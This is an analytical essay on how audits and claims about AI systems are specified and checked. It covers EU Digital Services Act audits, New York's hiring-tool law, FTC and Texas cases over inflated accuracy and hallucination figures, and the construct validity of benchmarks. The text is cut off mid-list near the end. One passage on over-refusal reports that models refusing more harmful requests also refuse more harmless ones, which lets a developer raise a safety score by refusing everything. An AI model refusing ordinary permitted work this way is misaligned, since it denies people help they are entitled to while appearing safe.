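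Audits differed even more on Article 28(2), which prohibits advertising based on profiling when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, EY took this to mean the age the user had stated, so a 12-year-old who enters a birth year of 1990 counts as an adult. For YouTube, EY reported that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that the service sorts minors from adults, but the public report gives neither a method nor an error rate. Either approach might be defensible, but a platform could pass under one and fail under the other.

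Holznagel traces EY's approach to its contract with Meta. EY agreed not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, and in its report it made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY rejected one of Meta's definitions. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember when a user had chosen a feed that did not use profiling. EY did not raise this in its report, perhaps because nobody had decided whether the law requires the choice to last.

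BDO's report on X likewise makes the company responsible for interpretations and benchmarks. BDO prints the text of the law under "audit criteria". For example, X must describe its recommender system in "plain and intelligible language", and BDO reports that it inspected the description and found the language plain and intelligible. FTI Consulting, which audited X the year before, applied readability tests to a similar requirement for X's terms and conditions and disclosed the benchmark. Another auditor could repeat that calculation, although a readability score doesn't measure whether a text is complete or true.

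BDO also had to state a materiality threshold, meaning the size of shortfall that would change its conclusion. It wrote that it had applied none for the advertising and recommender duties. Taken literally, this means a single unlabelled advertisement would put X in breach of the duty to label advertisements. BDO would presumably have tolerated some, since it concluded that X complied "in all material respects", but a reader cannot tell how many.

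### Duties that auditors declined to judge

In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. The Commission was investigating the companies over these duties, and the auditors reasoned that it might have evidence they hadn't seen. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) links this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. Three of those firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

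FTI was not following that guidance when it audited X. FTI concluded that X had failed to meet parts of its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, even though an investigation was open. One of its objections concerned X's policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts online also created risk.

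X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty over how to interpret the law. X then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the disputed duties. BDO said it lacked sufficient documentation of the "benchmarks/criteria underlying the formal proceedings", meaning the standard the Commission was applying.

BDO's report covers 75 requirements. BDO reached a positive conclusion on 51, some with comments, and declined to judge the 10 under investigation. For the other 14, X had reported no relevant events, so BDO checked only how X had designed its processes. One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Whether such an event has occurred depends on what "frequently" means. According to Holznagel, Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block in the affected area.

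X's two auditors also reached different results on record-keeping. FTI could not verify that X had kept the documents behind its risk assessment and gave no conclusion, while BDO gave a positive one. X may have improved its records between the audits, so the different results may not reflect a difference in how the firms judged them.

An auditor's positive conclusion may not cover the platform's algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended, which Holznagel considers a reason to audit them.

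### What the results add up to

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the conclusions in the second-round reports on 23 services. Positive conclusions rose from 72% of the total in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it has some interest in showing steady progress, but its breakdown by duty is useful.

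| Duty, second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records of the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Notify people of decisions on content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

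The same article of the DSA requires platforms to keep records and assess risks, and the same auditors judged both duties with the same rights of access. Yet they commented on risk assessment five times as often as on record-keeping. Part of the reason must be that keeping files is easier than assessing a platform's effect on elections. KPMG also points to the "broad and subjective interpretation" that the risk duties allow.

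Auditors reached negative conclusions most often on the notification duty. They could check whether a notice arrived promptly and explained how to appeal, although "promptly" still needs a definition. Auditors seem willing to fail a paying client when its records show that it didn't comply.

The share of negative conclusions on recommender systems fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% in the first round, depending on the duty. KPMG credits better disclosure, but notes that many platforms still don't adequately explain how they weight different signals. These duties cover what platforms tell users and which choices they offer, so a feed could meet them and still recommend harmful videos to teenagers.

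### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, the reason for the Eightfold audit, does what the DSA does not: it prescribes a calculation.

The calculation produces an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a screening tool advances 80 of 200 men, a rate of 40%, and 45 of 150 women, a rate of 30%. The men's impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

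Employers must also publish ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. Since the law sets no minimum, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under discrimination law. In small groups, chance alone can change the ratio a lot. An auditor who wants to give a verdict has to add criteria to those in the law, as BABL AI did for Eightfold.

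Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the use of a tool. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

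*Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. The interviewees described great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and they disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that unclear definitions had left auditors, vendors and employers to decide what the law meant in practice. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they do show that a formula was not enough to make the audits work.

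In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the department.

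The difference between one case and 17 may reflect how hard each team looked. But the comptroller's cases were only potential violations, because confirming one requires knowing whether the law covers the employer's tool.

### Signs of a missing criterion

Four features of these audits can help a reader recognise the same problem elsewhere.

One response was to give an opinion only on process. The DSA requires platforms to assess risks before they launch a feature likely to have a "critical impact", but doesn't define the term. The three firms that audited AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended clearer internal policies on when to make such an assessment. Albert observes that none of them identified a feature that should have triggered one, which would have required a view on what "critical" means.

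Auditors may also have used criteria they did not disclose. Perhaps EY had an error rate in mind when it wrote that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but readers cannot apply a number they haven't seen. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from a US government agency, treats disclosure of an audit's scope and method as critical, particularly when benchmarks vary. A company may have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential, but there is less obvious reason to keep the pass mark secret.

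A third sign is that readers cannot compare the results. Because of investigations, BDO gave X an overall "negative" opinion despite making no negative findings, while EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion. The YouTube audit report (Google, 2024) lists some duties under "partial compliance", a grade that is not in the Commission's rules. A year later, the Google Play report (Google, 2025) added a version of that grade for problems the company had since fixed.

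Such differences also affect KPMG's percentages. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article. Wikipedia's share of negative conclusions rose from zero in the first round to the highest of any service in the second, and this counting method may exaggerate the rise.

Finally, a report may give a figure without a verdict, as New York's law allows. Platforms' own risk reports sometimes do the same. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. Without the number of videos that TikTok missed, nobody can say whether 75.7 million is a good result.

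### Other explanations

Poor access, rather than missing criteria, could explain some of what auditors did. It explains a good deal in New York, where auditors struggled to get data, but less under the DSA, which entitles them to data, staff and test environments. EY wrote that Facebook had "cooperated fully" with its requests related to the investigation, yet EY still gave no conclusion on 14 duties. KPMG's problem with TikTok looks more like a lack of evidence, because the recommender had changed repeatedly and the firm could not assess all the changes. Better records would have helped, but KPMG would still have needed to define an "appropriate" alteration.

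Weak enforcement probably explains why so few New York employers publish audits. In Europe, by contrast, enforcement has led auditors to say less. By January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations under the DSA, and the firms that follow the industry guidance withhold conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert warns that if they also withhold conclusions during appeals, these duties could go unaudited for years. The Commission could end this by telling auditors to give conclusions anyway, as Holznagel recommends. Auditors would then need to decide what the duties mean, or the Commission would have to tell them.

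Conflicts of interest are the most serious rival explanation. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, and Albert says X replaced a critical firm with one it could expect to withhold its opinions. However, 19 of the 23 services in KPMG's count received a negative overall opinion in the second round. A single failed duty is enough for a negative opinion, and X's did not rest on even one, but the count is still hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors approve whoever pays them. FTI has also rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors two years in a row.

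The conflict probably does the most damage where criteria are vague. An auditor who wants to keep a client can choose the most lenient reading of "reasonable certainty" without breaking any rule. Fear of liability encourages the same choice, since a court or the Commission might later prefer another reading. Brown considers the absence of criteria for algorithmic behaviour the main lesson of the DSA audits, and argues that the assurance framework itself worked. This is too generous, because the framework also allowed firms to put the bare text of a law under the heading "audit criteria".

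The protection of minors is an early test of what happens when an authority supplies more detail. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the measures it expects from platforms, including age checks. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their processes with the guidelines, which they had not done in the previous year's reports. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and risk adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that reasoning. The guidelines have not settled the dispute, but the company and its auditor now disagree about a specific measure.

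## Rewriting a claim so that it can be tested

When no published standard covers a claim, someone has to write a criterion, and a good place to start is the wording of the claim. A company could truthfully say "Our software detects skin cancer with 95% accuracy" about software that misses every cancer. If 5% of the photographs in a test show cancer, a program that calls every mole harmless is right 95% of the time.

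### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim specifies eight things. Leaving out any of them allows a company to say something true that misleads its customers.

| Part | In the skin cancer claim | What a company could do if the claim left it out |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.1 on default settings | Test its best model and sell a cheaper one under the same name |
| Task | Deciding whether to refer a mole for biopsy | Test only whether the software can tell a melanoma from a freckle |
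| Users and setting | Family doctors with ordinary phone cameras | Use photographs that dermatologists took with special lenses |
| Property | Finding melanomas that a biopsy or a year of follow-up confirms | Report how often the software agrees with doctors, including when they are wrong |
| Measure | Share of those melanomas that the software refers | Report overall accuracy, which is easy to keep high when cancer is rare |
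| Threshold | At least 95% | Advertise "up to 95%", which one clinic reached |
| Period | Patients seen in 2025 | Quote its best month, or a result from 2021 |
| Exclusions | None; unreadable photographs count as missed | Drop the hardest third of the photographs as "unclear" |

Software that refers every mole would meet even the full eight-part claim, so the company also needs a claim that limits false alarms. An assessor should ask how many cases each exclusion removes, because exclusions can take out most of what a customer cares about. In the Eightfold audit, the results on sex left out the 43% of applicants whose gender was unknown.

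### Pieces Technologies and its "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Such software sometimes hallucinates, meaning it writes something false or misleading. In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had produced more than 1 million summaries in seven months, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%.

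The company later advertised much lower figures. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated them and settled with the company in September 2024. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the settlement cites advertised rates of below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal, so a hospital could not tell from them how "critical" differs from "severe".

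They are also a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure. Pieces may have improved that much, and its chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was improving rapidly. But the 2023 release also gives the rate as "<.001", and adding a percent sign to that would produce the later figure. There is no evidence that anyone made this mistake, but a clearly defined rate would have made it easy to rule out.

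Paxton called the metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It paid no penalty, but it must now disclose the definition of any such metric it advertises and how the metric is calculated. It must also tell customers about any known harmful uses of its products. The order lasts five years, although Pieces can ask to end it after one.

Pieces pointed out that the industry has no common standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. That is a fair reason for inventing its own categories, but the company could still have published them. It has since described part of its method. Its system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews and corrects the flagged ones. If the physician sees only the flagged summaries, any error that the second AI misses is not counted. If it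 missed half of the severe errors, the true rate would be at least double the reported rate.

Rewriting the claim starts with defining "severe". *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a 290-bed Japanese hospital, classed a hallucination as "major" if it affected diagnosis or management, and 10 of the 19 hallucinations met that definition. Abridge, another company that sells AI-written clinical notes, grades the severity of unsupported statements as minimal, moderate or major, and separately grades how well the transcript supports each statement. Far fewer errors will count as severe if the word means "could kill or permanently injure" than if it means "could change the treatment". Either definition could be useful to a hospital that knows which one the company chose.

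The unit matters just as much. In its 2023 release, Pieces counted errors per summary, and its first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 each. At 1 severe error per 1,000 summaries, up to 1 patient in 72 could have had a severe error in their summaries. A company could also count errors per statement. If each summary contained 20 statements, 1 severe error per 5,000 summaries would become 1 per 100,000 statements.

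Here is one possible rewriting. The version number and dates are invented.

| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2 of the inpatient summary tool, as installed at four named hospitals |
| Task | Summarising a patient's record during a hospital stay |
| Users and setting | Doctors, nurses and case managers on adult wards |
| Property | Absence of severe hallucinations: statements that the record contradicts or does not support, and that could lead to death or permanent injury if staff relied on them |
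| Measure | Summaries with at least one severe hallucination, as generated and before anyone corrects them, divided by all summaries in a random sample that two physicians compared with the records |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| Period | January to June 2024 |
| Exclusions | Children's wards; omissions, which need a claim of their own |

The physicians read every summary in the sample, including those that the second AI would have passed. They judge each error by what could happen if staff relied on it, so an error counts even if a nurse caught it.

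Omissions need a separate claim because a summary can be dangerous without containing anything false, for example if it leaves out a penicillin allergy. The Japanese study found one omission and classed it as major. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a larger trial of AI-drafted summaries in which missing details remained the main concern. In that trial, reviewers rated none of 100 summaries as likely to cause severe harm. This is encouraging, but 100 summaries are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 200.

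The rewritten claim would be expensive to support, since physicians would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. Pieces might prefer to advertise a less impressive rate that it could prove. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports more than 5.4 million summaries. For 5.4 million summaries, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 54 with a severe error, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 5,400.

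### What US regulators require as evidence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which covers advertising claims about AI. Its complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) concerns a tool that Workado advertised as 98.3% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Students in Norway had built the model behind the tool for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

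The 98.3% came from tests on academic text. On other kinds of text, the students' published results showed that the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and that it detected only 53.2% of AI-written text. Workado charged $49 a month for the tool and promoted it mainly for marketing copy and other plain language. It could have defended the claim "classifies research abstracts as written by a person or by ChatGPT with 98.3% accuracy", but that claim would have attracted few marketers.

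Even the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) uses the word "accuracy" loosely. Its "around 53 percent accuracy" is the share of AI-written texts that the model identified. The complaint's comparison with a coin toss is fair for those texts, but not for the mixture of human and AI writing, which the model classified correctly about three times in four.

In December 2024, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision Technologies that concerned an undefined property. IntelliVision had advertised face recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias" and, the FTC alleged, one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The complaint cites NIST's tests, in which the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The software was not among the 100 best algorithms on false non-match rate.

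In the view of Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, IntelliVision had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of "bias" because it had not explained what it meant by the word. One interpretation was that the software has the same rate of each type of error for every group, which it did not. Under Ferguson's rule, a company that leaves a word undefined has more to prove, whereas platforms in the Digital Services Act audits benefited from vague terms because auditors often accepted the platforms' definitions. A sensible rewrite of the claim would also replace "zero" with a limit, such as a false match rate for women no more than 1.2 times the rate for men, because measured error rates are almost never exactly equal.

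The FTC's final order allows Workado to advertise how well its detectors work only if it already has "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have produced and evaluated this evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. It must also be sufficient in light of all the relevant evidence, so Workado could not rely on the 98.3% and ignore the 74.5%. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) quotes a similar standard for IntelliVision's claims about bias, "competent and reliable testing".

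This standard works best in a field that has already agreed on its methods. In AI, it partly depends on methods that the profession has not yet agreed on. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, observes that the standards for such evidence are still being developed. The order partly compensates by requiring Workado to keep its test data and a record of why it thinks the data suits the expected uses.

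Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but the FTC declined. The FTC's analysis of the proposed order also described a requirement that Workado post a summary of the evidence on its website, but the final order doesn't include that requirement. Workado's customers may therefore learn less about how the company arrived at a figure than Pieces' customers will.

### Matching the claim to the test

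Workado had a real test result but made a broader claim than the result supported. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a three-step method for catching claims like this. The policy brief, which Stanford University published in September 2025, condenses a longer paper, *Measurement to Meaning*.

1. Decide what the claim is about. It may be something that a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The brief calls these a "criterion" and a "construct", so its "criterion" is not the assessor's benchmark.
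2. State the claim explicitly, for example "model A can be used as a calculator".
3. Review the evidence and ask whether it supports that claim. High marks in school arithmetic may support the calculator claim, but they would not show that the model is intelligent.

The third step involves five questions, each about a type of validity. For a claim that hospital summaries are accurate, the questions might be as follows.

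- Content: did the test include long and complicated stays as well as simple ones?
- Criterion: do the scores agree with an established measure, such as a full review of the records by specialists?
- Construct: do the scores reflect accuracy, or do reviewers give higher marks to fluent writing?
- External: would the result hold at a hospital that keeps its records differently?
- Consequential: what will happen if staff take a good score to mean that they can stop checking?

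Salaudeen and colleagues apply the method to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs average about 65%. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised science in general would need more evidence, such as questions from other fields and open-ended answers. They consider the claim of general graduate-level reasoning largely unsupported.

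The brief describes its ratings as subjective and has no rule for how much evidence is enough, so two assessors could use the method and still disagree about a borderline claim. The method is most useful earlier, when a company is deciding how far to narrow its wording.

### Splitting a broad claim into smaller ones

Sometimes narrowing a claim makes it useless to the customer. A hospital wants to know whether an AI system's summaries are safe to use, and no single test can establish that. Engineers handle this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. It breaks the broad claim into smaller ones that an assessor can test one by one.

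*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach for the US Department of Defense. Every system has the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope it will do what it is meant to do "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". Developers first divide this claim into sub-claims and decide what evidence each one needs and who must accept it. They then test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case. Once the system is in use, they monitor it and reassess it after major changes.

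The framework does not specify any performance levels, and Kapusta and colleagues do not work through an example. For the hospital, the sub-claims might be:

1. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries contain a severe hallucination.
2. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 leave out a fact whose absence could cause death or permanent injury.
3. Staff notice and correct at least 80% of severe errors before acting on them.
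4. The hospital repeats the tests after each update and withdraws any version that fails.

Together, the first three sub-claims imply that fewer than 4 in 100,000 summaries carry a severe error that staff fail to catch, because at most 20 in 100,000 initially contain one and staff miss a fifth of those. But if the 80% catch rate comes from an experiment with false statements only, and staff notice just 30% of omissions, the figure rises to 9 in 100,000. The assessor therefore has to check each sub-claim and the reasoning that connects them.

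Kapusta and colleagues describe a similar gap in military testing. Security testers might look for ordinary software weaknesses in a robot while a safety board approves its mechanical parts. Neither would discover that someone could make the robot move dangerously by showing its camera a misleading image.

### Past results and future use

The top-level claim in the defence framework is about what a system will do, which no test can observe. ISO/IEC 17029 (2019), the standard for bodies that check claims, uses "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use or projected outcome is plausible. Salaudeen and colleagues use "validating" more broadly.

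The rewritten Pieces claim covers January to June 2024, so an assessor could verify it. In 2023 the company's chief executive said it was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries. To validate such a forecast, an assessor would have to examine its assumptions, including that the model, the patients and the review process will stay much the same.

Advertisers often use the present tense, which blurs the difference between a past result and a prediction. "Our AI Detector can predict with 98.3% accuracy" sounds like both a fact about the product and a promise about the customer's next document. An assessor might have verified the students' result on research abstracts, but the claim would have failed validation for marketing copy because the test texts were too different from what customers would submit. A company can avoid the confusion by stating the past result and, separately,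 the conditions under which it expects similar results.

### When companies choose easy claims

This process starts from whatever a company chooses to claim. A company whose summaries often omit allergies could make a testable claim about the summaries' spelling, pass the test, and advertise the product as "independently verified". ISAE 3000 offers some protection because it requires an engagement to have a rational purpose, so an assessor could refuse a claim this trivial. But it also permits assurance on a single aspect of a system, so a claim about severe hallucinations that excludes omissions would probably be acceptable. A busy hospital manager might not notice the exclusion.

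Independent testing doesn't solve this either. Evaluation Cards, a project that documents the evidence behind AI test results, advises policymakers to treat a company's benchmark score as a claim and to look at who produced it. That is good advice, but a test can still be easy when an independent laboratory runs it honestly.

Alternatively, someone other than the company can set the criteria. In NIST's face recognition tests, developers choose neither the photographs nor the error rates that NIST reports. New York's hiring law prescribes the ratio that employers must publish. Under such rules, a company cannot avoid an awkward question, and customers can compare products. However, somebody has to write criteria for each use, which can take years, and outside bodies don't always write good ones. Pieces' advertised rate was flawed, but it was more specific than the "appropriate level" of accuracy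 in the EU's AI Act. Checking companies' own claims, by contrast, can start immediately, and a regulator can act against a specific claim that turns out to be false.

One compromise is a minimum list of claims that every product of a certain type must make. A regulator, a professional body or a group of large customers would write the list and decide how to measure each claim. The company would supply the figures, and an assessor would check them. For hospital summaries, the list could include severe hallucinations, severe omissions, the share of errors that staff catch, the results on the worst-performing ward, and known harmful uses. A company could still decline to give a figure, but customers would see that it was missing. Company accounts work in much the same way, since a firm can't submit its sales for audit and leave out its debts.

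Salaudeen and colleagues similarly recommend requiring developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before deploying AI in critical areas such as healthcare. This would make it harder for developers to run the tests first and choose a flattering claim afterwards, but they would still pick the claims.

With a minimum list, companies may work on the listed figures and neglect everything else, and the list would need updating as products change. It would also do little good if it left terms such as "severe" undefined, because each company could choose the narrowest meaning. Still, a committee could probably agree on five definitions sooner than on five pass marks, and hospitals could start comparing products while debate over the pass marks continued.

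## Choosing a measure that fits the claimed property

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions for testing language models for social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may have absorbed a stereotype, or it may be bad at reading comprehension. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed scoring method. Rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A company that claims its model is "less biased than last year's model, as measured by BBQ" could therefore state the version, threshold and period correctly and still be reporting better reading comprehension rather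 than less bias.

### From a property to a score

To measure how "safe" a system is, someone has to define the word, choose a measure and choose what to test. Each choice can go wrong separately. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy. It has four levels: the "background concept" (everything people mean by a word), the "systematized concept" (one explicit definition, tied to things an observer can count), the instruments used to count them, and the resulting measurements. The table applies the framework to a chatbot, mostly using their example of text that demeans people, and adds a row for the test set.

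| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The chatbot is "safe" | The customer is thinking of medical advice, the developer of insults |
| Definition | Its answers don't demean women, people over 40 or people with disabilities, for instance by comparing them to animals | The definition leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational" |
| Measure | Trained annotators count such passages per 1,000 answers | Annotators follow their own ideas, or a software bug drops one type of passage from the total |
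| Test set | A random sample of answers to real customers | The developer uses a public list of questions that no customer would ask |
| Score | 2 passages per 1,000 answers | A reader takes it as proof that the chatbot is safe in every sense |

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for checking that a measure is fully specified: the amount of a concept in a population of instances. "Demeaning passages per 1,000 answers to customers in 2025" fits this template, but "Safety score: 87" leaves out the population.

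Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from naming a concept to building a test for it, without defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to settle the details themselves, such as whether a true generalisation about a group counts. An assessor could rerun such a test and get the developer's score, but neither of them could say exactly what the score measured.

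A definition can also be clear but too narrow. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, often cope well with technical faults such as a timeout but fail when a user words the same request differently. A developer who defines robustness as surviving technical faults could truthfully call such an agent robust, though its customers would probably disagree.

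Wallach and colleagues point out that writing the definition down separately lets people who are not engineers argue about it. A disability group can object to an omission from a list of demeaning phrases, but it is unlikely to find that omission in scoring code.

### Evidence that a measure fits

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they collect several kinds of evidence, of which Wallach and colleagues list seven.

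- Face validity: the test looks reasonable to someone who knows the subject. This is the weakest kind.
- Content validity: the test covers the important parts of the property and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with other, already validated tests of the same property.
- Discriminant validity: the scores don't simply follow some other property. BBQ accuracy does badly here.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict something outside the test, such as which hospital summary tools lead to more medication errors.
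- Hypothesis validity: the scores confirm what people already know. If users often complain about demeaning text, answers with high scores should attract more complaints.
- Consequential validity: using the scores has acceptable effects. A company that blocks every answer its test flags as demeaning might also block advice to disabled people who ask about their own experiences.

An assessor rarely needs all seven to the same degree. Salaudeen and colleagues explain which evidence matters most for which claim. If the claim is about what the test directly measures, such as accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, the main issues are whether the questions cover the subject and whether the result holds in other settings. If a company uses the same score to predict results on a PhD qualifying exam, it needs evidence that the score predicts those results, but it doesn't need to define "scientific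 reasoning".

A claim about reasoning itself is much harder to support because it requires convergent and discriminant evidence, plus a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to what a tester can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI evaluation lacks such an explicit theory. This is a strong reason to push companies towards claims about things an assessor can measure directly.

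### What happened when researchers checked

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how the makers of language-model benchmarks justify them. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. An AI model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then settled on 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

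| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| It offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| It compares the benchmark with others for similar properties | 35.2% |
| It compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| It uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. At least 27% of the benchmarks used "convenience sampling", taking whatever questions were at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is little evidence of how the model handles larger numbers.

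These percentages are rough. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing on about 76% of papers. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of these conferences. The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Still, the gaps are far too large to be explained by reviewers misclassifying papers.

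Desai and colleagues examined the scores instead of the papers. They ran 56 benchmarks and kept 48, dropping four on which most models scored about the same and four with formatting problems. They reasoned that two tests of the same property should rank models in a more similar order than two tests of different properties.

Safety tests often failed the first part. Tests that shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal" often had near-zero or negative correlations, so a model could do well on one and badly on another. Rankings for gender bias on one benchmark were closer to rankings for racial bias on the same benchmark than to rankings for gender bias on other benchmarks, so the benchmark mattered more than the demographic group. Capability tests had the opposite problem. Rankings on "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests were about as similar as rankings on two reasoning tests, which makes it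 hard to argue that the labels refer to different abilities.

Desai and colleagues caution that "bias" may cover several unrelated things, in which case weak correlations don't prove that the tests are bad. This is fair, but whether or not the tests are bad, a good result on one of them cannot support the unqualified claim that a model is unbiased.

Over-refusal tests, which check whether a model turns down harmless requests, measured something distinct from tests of refusing harmful ones. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a safety score by making its model refuse more of everything, so a criterion for safe refusals needs both measures.

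### Whether scores predict behaviour in use

Neither study tracked models in use, and there is little direct evidence on this. The closest recent work, the study behind Princeton's comment, covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only marginally. Reliability here combines consistency, robustness and the ability to recognise when a task is likely to fail. A buyer who chooses a product for its higher accuracy score may therefore not get a more dependable one.

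However, these results also come from benchmarks, and only a few. The researchers call their findings preliminary, though they say field reports of AI agents are consistent with them. Newer models may also do better. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that tests of AI agents do not support the productivity claims people base on them, but that evidence concerns what the tests measure and does not compare scores with later results.

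A convincing study would be fairly simple to design. Several hospitals could use different summary tools for six months, record the severe errors, and see whether the tools that scored best in testing made the fewest. Until someone runs such a study for a given use, an assessor should treat any claim that relies on test scores to predict performance in that use as unproven.

### Fairness as the hard case

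A company can choose one sensible measure of fairness and still contradict another. Suppose a lender's software flags applicants who are likely to default, and the lender refuses everyone it flags. Four quantities describe how the software treats a group of applicants.

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who would default.
- TPR is the true positive rate, the share of those defaulters whom the software flags.
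- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged applicants who would in fact default.
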